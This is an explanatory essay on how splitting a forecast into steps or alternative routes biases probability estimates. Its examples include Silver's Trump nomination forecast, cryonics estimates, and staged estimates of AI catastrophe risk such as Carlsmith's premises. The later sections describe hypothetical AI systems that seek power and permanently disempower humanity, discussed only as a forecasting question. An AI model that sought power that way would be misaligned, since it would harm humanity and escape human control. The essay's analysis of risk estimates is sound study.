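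Splitting an outcome into scenarios can raise experts' probability estimates too. Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2001) asked specialists how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been to end more violently than it did. Some considered the violent endings in separate groups, based for example on whether the fighting would have stayed in the Caribbean and whether anyone would have used nuclear weapons. They gave war a higher probability than those who considered all the violent endings together. There is no way to tell which group was more accurate. Listing the endings may have reminded some specialists of real dangers that hindsight had hidden, and it may have made others take far-fetched ones too seriously.

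The direction isn't certain either. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that poor examples can lower the total. They asked how likely a person was to die of disease, and for some participants they replaced "disease" with a list such as "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease". Those participants gave a lower probability than people who saw only the word "disease", presumably because the examples drew their attention to less common causes of death. But they gave one probability for the whole list. If people judge each item separately and an analyst adds up the answers, the total is much more likely to rise, since every extra item adds its own probability.

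### Required steps lower the total

A direct judgment tends to be too high when many things all have to go right. Maya Bar-Hillel showed this in 1973 with bets on colored marbles. One bet won if a player drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another won if the player drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is only 48% (0.9 to the seventh power). They also preferred the 50% bet to one with a 52% chance, which won if the player drew red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. People seem to start from the probability of a single draw and adjust too little, so they overestimate the chance that every draw succeeds and underestimate the chance that at least one does.

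In the usual version of the ten-lock problem, a burglar has a 90% chance of opening each of ten locks on a safe. The chance of opening all ten is 35%, but people tend to guess far higher. More experience doesn't necessarily correct this. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), people who saw more of the component events gave estimates for combinations that tracked the correct values more closely but were still too high.

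For marbles, then, an analyst who splits the question and multiplies gets a lower, more accurate answer. This works because people know the probability of each draw and the draws are independent. Both conditions are rare outside the laboratory.

The answer depends heavily on whether the locks are independent. Suppose half of all burglars are experts who open every lock, and the other half are amateurs who open 80% of them. An unknown burglar still has a 90% chance of opening any particular lock, but his chance of opening all ten is 55%, because every expert succeeds and so do about a tenth of the amateurs. If he has opened nine, the chance that he opens the tenth is about 98%, since he is probably an expert. People who answer "more than half" to the original problem may be wrong about that puzzle, but their answer may hold for most burglars. A forecaster who multiplies ten 90% estimates as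 if they were independent makes the opposite mistake, which is the starting point of Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument against multi-step estimates.

Tversky and Kahneman found in 1982 that professionals can give a combination of events a higher probability than one of its parts. They asked 115 forecasters at a conference about events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension, because it happens only if the suspension does.

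Tversky and Kahneman explained that an invasion makes the suspension easier to imagine, and they called such judgments the conjunction fallacy. The contradiction doesn't show which estimate was wrong. The people who estimated 0.47% may have guessed too high because the story was vivid. Or the people who estimated 0.14% may have been less accurate because they didn't think of Poland, a useful consideration that the other group was given. Neither event happened, but that is only weak evidence about which estimate was better, because both were below 1%.

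A forecaster who splits the combination into steps has to estimate the probability of an invasion before judging its consequences. That usually produces a much lower number than imagining the whole sequence at once. But this is the probability of only one route to a suspension of relations. To get the total probability of a suspension, the forecaster has to add the probabilities of the other routes.

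### Listing the parts of a task lengthens the estimate

People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, which Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) suspected that this happens partly because people don't think of all the parts of a task. In five experiments, participants estimated how long they would take to do tasks like holiday shopping, formatting a document or preparing food. Those who first listed the parts of a task gave longer estimates, and the effect was larger for tasks with more parts.

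Darryl Forsyth and Christopher Burt (2008) had people schedule time for a task as a whole or for each of its subtasks. In three experiments, people scheduled more time in total for the subtasks than for the whole task. Rounding probably doesn't explain the difference, because it persisted when people marked the time on a line instead of writing a number.

This resembles the unpacking effect in probability judgments, and it has similar exceptions. Constantinos Hadjichristidis, Barbara Summers and Kevin Thomas (2014) found that naming a task's unusual components lengthened time estimates when those components take a long time and shortened them when they take little time. Naming components that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

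Kruger and Evans found that the longer estimates were less biased, as one would expect if people start out too optimistic. Forsyth and Burt compared one allocation with another, which doesn't by itself show whether the longer estimates are better. A longer estimate is more accurate only if the shorter one was too short, and listing the parts does not keep the estimate from growing too long.

Adding up parts, unlike multiplying them, can make the percentage error of the total smaller than that of each part. If ten stages of equal length each have an independent error of 30%, the total is typically off by about 9.5%, because delays in some stages offset time saved in others. Adding doesn't cancel shared optimism or make up for a stage that everyone forgot.

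Splitting a project into stages can even make the schedule too short if people give the most likely time for each stage. Suppose a project has five stages in sequence, and each independently has a 70% chance of taking one week and a 30% chance of taking three. The most likely time for each stage is one week, which adds up to five weeks. But the chance of finishing in five weeks is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, and the average is eight weeks. Adding the average time for each stage instead gives the correct average total.

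Magne Jørgensen (2004) had seven teams of professionals estimate one software project as a whole and another, of similar size, by adding up estimates for its activities. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the added-up estimates had 49% smaller errors. Jørgensen noticed that teams could estimate a whole project well if someone remembered a very similar one, and he recommended adding up activities when nobody did. Seven teams are too few to establish the size of the gain, and no team used both methods on the same project.

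Terry Connolly and Doug Dean (1997) compared student programmers' estimates for whole tasks with their estimates for the parts. The programmers' ranges were far too narrow, and those that were supposed to include the actual effort 98% of the time did so only about 60% of the time. The total for a schedule built from such ranges will look much more certain than it should, however carefully the stages are listed.

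### Using the direction of the change

Many real questions involve both kinds of split. Suppose a burglar can enter a house through the door, a window or the roof. Each route has three obstacles, and the burglar has an independent 50% chance of getting past each one. The chance of getting in by any one route is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If the burglar tries all three routes, and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 33%. An analyst who carefully lists the obstacles at the door but forgets the window and the roof will estimate 12.5%. Another who lists twelve ways into the house and guesses the chance of each may well end up above 33%.

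Suppose a third analyst directly estimates 25%. Knowing how the other two split the question, we can predict that the first will give a lower probability and the second a higher one, but we can't tell who is right. The first analyst's estimate could be lower because it corrects a direct judgment that overrated a chain of steps, or because it leaves out other routes. The second's could be higher because it includes routes that the direct judgment missed, or because it gives a little probability to everything on a long list. Deciding between them requires checking whether the list of routes is complete, whether each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and whether the forecasters know more about the parts than about the whole.

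## The multiple-stage fallacy, premise by premise

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain usually gives a lower number than guessing the probability of the outcome directly. The lower number is right for marbles drawn from a bag, because people know the chance of each draw. Some writers on AI risk think the product is usually too low for real events, and they call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. The name comes from Yudkowsky's 2016 post about an election forecast. Yudkowsky is an AI researcher who thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it.

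### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* gives them as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2%.

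By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. By Silver's logic, he should have had a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win.

The case bears on two of Silver's numbers, the 2% for the nomination and the 25% for the last two stages. Events with a 2% probability happen one time in fifty, so the win alone is weak evidence against the 2%. It does favor a forecaster who had said 12%, and so gave the win six times as much probability. But Yudkowsky picked the case after the forecast had failed. The same six stages would have given the right answer for Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, the earlier candidates to whom Silver's site compared Trump, and successful forecasts like those are less likely to be written about.

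The 25% looks like a better test, because the first four stages had happened. But traders in March 2016 also knew the polls, the delegate counts and how Trump's rivals were doing. If 25% was right on average over all the ways Trump could have passed four stages, his chance would be 74% in some of them and near zero in others. With that average, his chance could be 74% or more in at most about a third of cases (25/74). So the market price is some evidence against Silver's number, though not much.

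A forecaster could even have accepted both a 2% chance that Trump would win the nomination and a 74% chance that he would pass the last two stages if he passed the first four, by giving him a 2.7% chance of passing those four. Arbital makes a similar distinction. Silver may not have been wrong to give Trump a low chance in advance. The more likely error was to think that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have no better than even odds at each of the other two.

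Other explanations have nothing to do with multiplying. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports Silver's own explanation that his early numbers were "subjective odds" and did not come from a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argues that the polls had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver went beyond them. In early January, with four stages left, Silver gave Trump a 12 or 13% chance. Four stages at 50% each would give 6%, so by then Silver's estimate was above what the stages implied and still far too low.

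Silver later suggested that 10–12% would have been a better starting figure. A forecaster gets roughly that by assuming every success rate is equally likely, then counting six or eight similar candidates who all lost. Wang doubted that Silver would have revised the number if Trump had lost.

### Three reasons a product might be too low

Yudkowsky gives three reasons why staged estimates come out too low. First, forecasters multiply the chance of each step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened, or they assume it but adjust the later chances too little. Second, they leave out other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid numbers near 100%, so each extra step lowers the product for any event. A skeptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more steps.

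None of this contradicts the chain rule, which is a theorem, so any error in a staged estimate must be in its numbers or its list of stages. Several readers of the post objected to the word "fallacy" because people can use it to dismiss a staged estimate without saying which of its numbers is wrong.

### Steps that share a cause

Suppose a plan needs six steps, and a forecaster thinks the people running it are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If they are competent, each step has a 95% chance of success. If they aren't, each step has a 35% chance. In either case, the steps are independent.

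The forecaster should give any single step a 65% chance, the average of 95% in the competent world and 35% in the other. The chance that all six steps succeed is 37%, the average of 73.5% in the competent world and 0.2% in the other. Multiplying the six 65% estimates gives only 7.5%.

| Step | Right probability, given the earlier steps | Right chance of getting this far | Product of 65%s |
|---|---|---|---|
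| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 88% | 45% | 27% |
| 4 | 92% | 41% | 18% |
| 5 | 94% | 39% | 12% |
| 6 | 95% | 37% | 7.5% |

Each success is evidence of being in the competent world. After three successes the forecaster should be 95% sure of it, so the fourth step is much more likely to succeed than it seemed at the start. Conditioning on the earlier steps only partly solves the problem if the forecaster adjusts too little. One who moves only halfway from 65% to the right number at every step estimates an 18% chance that all the steps succeed, about half the right answer.

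Shared causes can't make a chain more probable than its least likely step, so six steps that each look 65% likely on their own could have a joint probability anywhere from 0% to 65%, depending on how they affect one another. The joint probability can also be lower than it would be if the steps were independent. For example, if the first step is a serious accident that leads to strict regulation, the second step may become less likely, and a forecaster who ignores this will get a product that is too high.

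Yudkowsky thinks people adjust too little when they only imagine the earlier steps. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi, Osherson and colleagues (2012) tested something close to this by asking 60 Princeton undergraduates about swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group watched an experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won one state, then estimated the chance that he had the same result in a second state. Another group only supposed the result in the first state. A third group heard nothing about any other state.

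| Group | Average estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Heard about no other state | 51% | 0.29 |

The two results matched in 60% of the pairs. The students who learned the first result went slightly too far, and those who supposed it gave nearly the same estimate as the third group. The squared error of those who supposed it was no better than that of always saying 50%. If a forecaster fell short by the same amount at each of five later steps, saying 53% where 60% was right, the product of those probabilities would be a little over half what it should be.

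Each group had only 20 students, and nobody had to suppose more than one thing at a time. In two similar experiments with decks of cards, the students who only supposed were again less accurate, but their average answers were about the same as the others', so supposing doesn't always bias answers in one direction. The result still matters for long-range forecasts, because someone estimating the fifth step of a story about AI in 2050 can't look up whether the first four happened.

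### Routes that the list leaves out

If the outcome can also happen when one of the steps fails, the product of their probabilities is only a lower bound. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's forecast. Arbital does give an example from that forecast: Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight in the sixth. This could equally count as a conditional probability that was too low, because if passing the fifth stage means winning a majority of the delegates, passing the sixth is nearly automatic.

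A more recent estimate of AI risk shows how much a list of stages can leave out. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog broke the book's argument into five stages. The blogger gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they can then overpower humanity. The product is 2.6%.

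Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, points out that the blogger separately put the chance of a catastrophe from deliberate misuse at 8%. The blogger made no arithmetic error, since the five stages were meant to cover only AI systems that turn against people. But a reader who took 2.6% as the total risk from AI would underestimate it by a factor of about four, by the blogger's own figures.

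*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that critics give too much weight to omitted routes and too little to how the steps are related. Five steps that can each happen or not happen give 32 combinations, but according to the post, most of these are very unlikely to lead to the outcome.

A few general beliefs influence many of the step estimates. Someone who thinks that technology advances in sudden jumps will rate several steps of an AI takeover as more likely than someone who doesn't. When the doubter supposes that the early steps have happened, they may revise their view of those steps but not the general belief that determines their later estimates.

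The other is that people often make staged estimates because somebody disagrees with them. If the other person expected the first three steps and you didn't, then supposing those steps happened should make you trust that person more about the fourth, even if you can't see how they got it right. The post compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for the bets were unrelated.

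The post also cites a theorem about an idealized reasoner. Suppose a simple procedure produces an endless series of statements that don't contradict what the reasoner already accepts. As the series gets longer, the reasoner's probability for the next statement, given that all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100%. The theorem describes a limit and gives no figure for a chain of five or six steps.

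Trusting the other person raises the later conditional probabilities, but it doesn't make the early steps more likely. Almost any chain of claims, however silly, has someone who believes all of it. If four of a crank's six predictions came true, it would be sensible to take the other two seriously, but the whole story would still be no more probable than its least likely part.

The post's only data come from people who reviewed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's multi-step estimate of the probability of AI takeover. Reviewers who gave one step a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too, with a positive correlation in 13 of 15 pairs of steps. The post puts almost no weight on this. The same pattern could appear even if every reviewer had conditioned perfectly, as long as they held different views.

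### Timid numbers

Yudkowsky's third claim is that cutting an event into more steps can push its apparent probability as low as you like. The extremizing formula can show how this happens if a is set to 0.63, which turns 90% into 80%. Suppose a forecaster who is always this timid cuts an event into equal steps and judges each one, and the event's right probability is 53%.

| Number of steps | Right probability of each step | What the forecaster says | Forecaster's total |
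|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| 3 | 81% | 71% | 36% |
| 6 | 90% | 80% | 26% |
| 12 | 95% | 86% | 17% |
| 24 | 97% | 91% | 10% |

Every row describes the same event. When the forecaster judges it as a whole, timidity hardly matters, because 53% is already close to 50%. When the event is split into 24 steps, the forecaster gives each step 91%, which seems confident enough, but the 24 estimates multiply to about 10%.

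Yudkowsky notes that the market's 74% for Trump clearing both of his last two stages must have meant something like 90% for one and 80% for the other. Anyone who had written down those numbers in advance would have looked overconfident, especially to readers who know that events people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time.

One reader replied that people are overconfident far more often than underconfident, so underconfidence shouldn't be the main worry. Evidence from other subjects is mixed, as intelligence analysts were underconfident while people estimating quantities were overconfident. Whether the step estimates are underconfident, and by how much, probably depends on who makes them and what they are about.

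The claim also applies only to steps that are more likely than not. The same timid forecaster would put a 20% step at 29%, so three such steps would multiply to 2.5% instead of 0.8%. Three of the five stages in the blogger's estimate are below 50%. Harms says the estimate contains all three errors, but if the blogger was as timid as the forecaster in the table, correcting for that would lower the total from 2.6% to 1.3%.

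The two 30% estimates are a better target for this criticism. If ordinary training has failed to make the systems safe, the problem is probably harder than people thought, and better methods are more likely to fail as well. The blogger says that each estimate is already conditional on the earlier stages failing. Harms answers that telling yourself you are conditioning on them doesn't prevent the error. If the second 30% should have been 60%, the total doubles to 5.2%, so most of this part of the dispute is about one number, which both sides could argue about directly.

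### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's worst example was about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Jeff Kaufman asked whether it was worth about $300 a year. People's guesses about the chance of revival ran from one in two to less than one in a million, and nobody gave reasons. Kaufman listed about thirty things that could go wrong and estimated the probability of each. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

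In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered the charges one at a time. The probabilities were already conditional, as Kaufman had noted in a footnote. For example, the chance that the cryonics company goes out of business was the chance given that society hasn't collapsed. Kaufman saw only one serious route to revival, scanning the brain and running it as a computer program, and put physical revival below 0.1%. Kaufman also denied that the skepticism came from motivated reasoning, having wanted cryonics to work and decided beforehand what probability would justify signing up.

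Kaufman conceded more on the other points, agreeing that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen and that this is a reason to take staged predictions less seriously. The first version of the list also had so many "other" entries that they added up to a 75% chance of failure for unnamed reasons, and Kaufman later reduced that figure.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post showed how demanding it is to condition each estimate on the earlier steps succeeding. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would both go well. If both did, one possible explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Nearly all the later obstacles would then shrink too, and Kaufman would have had to lower about ten more estimates to match.

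In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman reported what six people got from the same kind of list. Five put the chance of failure at 35%, 80%, 89%, 96% and 98%, and Kaufman put the chance of success at one in 1,500. So such a list evidently doesn't always lead to a tiny chance of success. Much of the gap came from disagreement over whether the freezing process preserves enough of the brain, where estimates of failure ran from 0% to 95%. If Kaufman had said 33% there, like one of the others, instead of 95%, the chance of success would have been about one in 110. Five of the six still put success at 20% or less, which one would expect if the method is biased, but also if cryonics is unlikely to work.

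### Does the method mislead in practice?

Kaufman mainly asked for evidence. Silver's forecast and the cryonics list are only two cases, and nobody knows yet how the second will turn out. Kaufman's counterexample was the conversion funnel, in which web businesses estimate the share of visitors who take each step toward a purchase and multiply the shares. According to Kaufman, this works much better than guessing the overall rate.

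The funnel is a good example of the chain rule, but it avoids the errors that Yudkowsky has in mind. A company that counts how many people reached one page and how many of those went on to the next is measuring a conditional probability, even if no one thinks of it that way. The measurement also isn't affected by a forecaster's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Someone guessing the probability of each step toward a unique event has no such counts and can make both errors.

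Another commenter, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, recalled that the top forecasters used staged estimates all the time and that nobody considered them inaccurate. This is one person's memory, but it fits the experiment by Wright and colleagues, in which multiplying probabilities gave forecasts about as good as direct ones. But their compound events had only two parts, and these errors can build up much less over two steps than over six.

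People tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole, so a direct estimate isn't a neutral standard for checking the product of the stage probabilities. When the product is lower than the direct estimate, the difference may correct for that bias.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* claims that staged estimates are systematically low. Its author was 75% confident that the post's claims, including this one, were largely correct, but noted that people often claim to know this from experience and that he hadn't seen good evidence for it. Settling the question would take a large set of chains with four or more steps. Similar people would estimate each chain both in stages and directly, and the estimates would be scored after the events.

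### The same error in reverse

When an outcome requires several steps to go right, the failure of any one step leads to the opposite outcome. The blogger's five stages must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, so multiplying their probabilities makes catastrophe look unlikely. A pessimist can argue that two dozen things must all go right for humanity to survive. If each has a 95% chance, the chance that all of them go right is 29%. For a 90% chance of survival, each would need a 99.6% chance, and few people would give an estimate that high.

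Harms uses an example like this to show the problem with picking a reasonable-looking number for each step. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows little about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year sounds about right. Using 99% for each of the hundred years implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

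Listing alternative routes has the same effect. If a forecaster thinks of ten ways for something to happen and gives each a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65% if the ways are independent. With twenty ways, it is 88%. People tend to give every item on a list some probability just because it is there, so a long enough list can make almost anything look likely. Writers seldom write out this calculation. More often they say that something could happen in many ways and leave the reader to conclude that it probably will.

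Ignoring a shared cause makes a list of alternatives look too likely, whereas it makes a chain of required steps look too unlikely. Suppose each of the ten routes has a 19% chance in a dangerous world and a 1% chance in a safe one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%, compared with 65% if the routes were independent, because the successes bunch together in the dangerous world.

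Kaufman gives an example of the reverse error. Someone says there is a 50% chance of going to war, but also gives 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. Unless the two wars would only happen together, the last two estimates imply that war is more than 50% likely. An opponent can then quote whichever figure suits their argument.

### Checks on a staged estimate

Several checks follow from these examples, and most of them take a few minutes.

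- Before giving a number for a later step, describe the world in which the earlier steps have happened and say what probably caused them. If the number is the same as it would have been without them, there should be a reason why the steps are unrelated.
- Name the largest shared cause, such as how hard it is to make AI systems safe. Estimate the chain once supposing that it is hard and once supposing that it is easy, then average the two totals, weighted by how likely each case is. In the two-world example this gives the right answer, 37%, although the forecaster never has to work out how a success at one step should change the next.
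- Suppose that each step fails, and ask whether the outcome could still happen. If the listed steps cover about two thirds of the ways it could come about, a product of 10% means a total of about 15%.
- Cut the chain differently. The right total doesn't depend on the number of steps, so if merging six steps into three raises it from 26% to 36%, as in the table of timid forecasts, the step estimates probably aren't extreme enough.
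- Estimate the opposite outcome from its own list. Someone who gets 3% for a catastrophe by listing what must go wrong, and 30% for safety by listing what must go right, has 67 points left over and should trust neither number.
- Make a direct estimate as well, preferably before doing the multiplication. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a system for training language models to forecast, tells them to work out chained probabilities explicitly and then treat the result as one more piece of evidence, only as good as its assumptions.

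Reading the chain from the end also helps. In August 2015, anyone could have asked Silver to imagine that Trump had won early states, outlasted most of the field and reached the last two stages, and asked whether 25% still sounded right.

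## Estimates of catastrophic AI risk, step by step and direct

Outsiders have tested Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate of AI risk more than any other. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) estimates how likely it is that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070, with disastrous results. More than thirty other people, 21 of them superforecasters, have since given their own probabilities for most or all of the same steps.

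The estimate concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans and understand what gaining power would let them do. The argument has six premises, and the probability given to each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
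|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
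| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the total the most. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and ordinary testing would probably expose many unsafe systems. The 40% for disempowerment reflects the large gap between $1 trillion of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) and the loss of all human control.

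Carlsmith treated these numbers as rough. The central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on mood, and combining low or high guesses for the premises gave anything from 1% to 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10% without giving new numbers for the premises. Raising the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, increases of at most 12 points each, is enough to double the original total. A reader in late 2026 who considers the first two premises settled can set both to 100%, which gives 9.9%. The other four numbers can stay the same because they already assume that the first two premises are true.

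Carlsmith discussed the multiple-stage fallacy and accepted that the 5% estimate omits some routes to catastrophe, for which Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two. In a later online exchange, Carlsmith doubted that the omitted routes make up more than about half of the total risk, which would still allow a total of 10%.

To check whether the number of premises had lowered the total, Carlsmith also restated the argument with three. Carlsmith kept the probability that APS systems become feasible at 65%, then gave 35% to a merged premise about the difficulty of making them safe and 20% to another about disempowerment and catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because Carlsmith had tried to keep the versions consistent with each other and was used to thinking in six premises.

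### What the reviewers' totals can test

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review the argument, and twelve of them let it publish their answers. Nine gave a probability for each of the six premises and an overall probability. In the table, the middle column shows the product of each reviewer's six numbers, and the last column shows the overall probability the reviewer stated.

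| Reviewer | Product of six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |

Reviewers could state a total that differed from the product of their step estimates, but eight of the nine totals match it almost exactly. Lifland wrote out the multiplication. Most of these eight totals are probably just the product, so we can't use them to learn whether direct judgments would have been higher.

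Daniel Kokotajlo, who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, is the exception. If his direct estimate of 65% is right, then either his answers on the six premises are too low and should average about 93% instead of 87%, or about a third of the risk comes from routes that the premises leave out. Both explanations are plausible, and one person's estimates aren't enough to tell which is right.

When a critic complained about the method, Carlsmith predicted that most people who rejected the total would disagree with the premises, not the multiplying. The table mostly supports this. Kokotajlo's stated total of 65% is about 13 times Carlsmith's 5%. Substituting Kokotajlo's answers for Carlsmith's raises the product 8.5 times, and Kokotajlo's stated total is only 1.5 times that product. Nate Soares used three premises instead of six, gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, and arrived at 77% or more. So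 multiplying doesn't force a low total on people who are willing to give high probabilities for each premise. It may still have lowered the totals of reviewers who were more hesitant to give high probabilities for each step than for the whole.

David Thorstad's total of about one in five million comes mainly from a 0.1% chance that safe systems are much harder to build and a 0.5% chance that the harm grows into disempowerment. If the 0.1% premise came true, Thorstad would have been badly wrong about how AI works, which ought to weaken confidence in the 0.5%. But raising the 0.5% to 20% would multiply the total by 40 and still leave it below 0.001%, and no change to the later premises could lift it above 0.1%.

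### The superforecasters' numbers

In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment had 21 superforecasters answer the same questions separately. Ten of them also counted as AI experts. They then debated the questions on a shared platform with other superforecasters, and everyone could update their answers until May 2023. The table gives the median answer in each round.

| Premise | Carlsmith | September 2022 | May 2023 |
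|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Much harder to make safe | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product** | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| **Stated total** | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. Carlsmith didn't move far toward their view, partly because their written arguments didn't persuade him. He also thought the last premise, that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, was more a question of ethics than of forecasting.

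In September 2022, the superforecasters' stated total risk was only a third of the product of their medians for each step, which suggests that multiplying makes risks look too large. In May 2023, it was about five times the product, which suggests the opposite.

The comparison is unreliable because the product of the median estimates for each step can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products, even when no forecaster has made an error. Suppose forecaster A gives two steps 90% and 10%, B gives them 10% and 90%, and C gives both 90%. The median for each step is 90%, and those medians multiply to 81%, but the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 81%, with a median of 9%. If C gives both steps 10% instead, the medians multiply to 1%, while the median of the forecasters' products is still 9%.

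A better comparison is between each superforecaster's total and the product of that person's own premise estimates. In the first round, 17 of the 21 gave one clear number for each premise and one for the total. For 13 of them, the total matches the product apart from rounding. Among the other four, one gave a total of 12% where the product was 16%, and another gave 5% where it was 2.8%.

The other two people's direct estimates were much higher than the products of their premises, at 15% against 0.4% and 5% against 0.007%. Better conditioning on the early premises can't explain gaps this large. The person who stated 15% put the last premise at 10%, so the product could be at most 10% even if the first five were certain. These two may have been counting kinds of AI catastrophe that the six premises don't cover.

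Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from estimating the total directly, and in which direction. Thirteen of the 17 totals equaled the product, so most of the superforecasters either saw little difference or reported the product anyway.

Good Judgment collected a more direct estimate in a separate set of questions. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would wipe out humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. Together these imply about a 2.4% chance of both events, compared with the 1% for a catastrophe by 2070.

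Part of that difference is expected, because the 2.4% estimate covers 130 more years. The questions also concern different systems. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some powerful tasks, so it makes sense that the superforecasters thought it more likely than AGI by 2070, although a gap of 80% to 40% is large. Because the deadline and the definition both differ, the ratio between 2.4% and 1% is weak evidence about the effect of splitting the question.

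### Whether survival or catastrophe needs more to go right

Several critics objected to the list of premises. In Carlsmith's version, humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false. Soares argued that survival requires many things to go right, so a forecaster should instead list the requirements for survival and multiply their probabilities.

Eli Lifland, whose total was 30%, made a similar point using the "win conditions" of board games, which are positions from which a player is fairly sure of winning. For AI, a win condition would be a stable state in which nobody is going to release a system that takes over. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's list leads readers to ask whether some particular system will disempower humanity, which sounds unlikely, when the harder requirement is that every developer avoids releasing such a system. If that is very difficult, some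 of the premises deserve probabilities near 100%, which people are reluctant to give.

Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing safe AI, mediocre futures without any catastrophe, and disasters unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it is important to reach a state in which nobody releases a dangerous system. Lifland answered that one can ask which states would be stable enough to avoid a catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal.

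Carlsmith had already written a version of the argument in positive terms, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. But that version only negates each of the six premises, so it doesn't prompt readers to consider the many separate developers whose systems could make "some APS systems seek power" true.

The number of developers matters less if their failures share a cause. Carlsmith's report discusses both how having more developers raises the chance that one of them is reckless and how the difficulty of making the systems safe affects them all.

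The 2025 exchange between Bentham's Bulldog and Harms raised the same issue from the opposite direction. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% estimate comes from five stages that must all go wrong, but the blogger phrased most of them as ways humanity could survive. Multiplying the probabilities shows how much each stage contributes.

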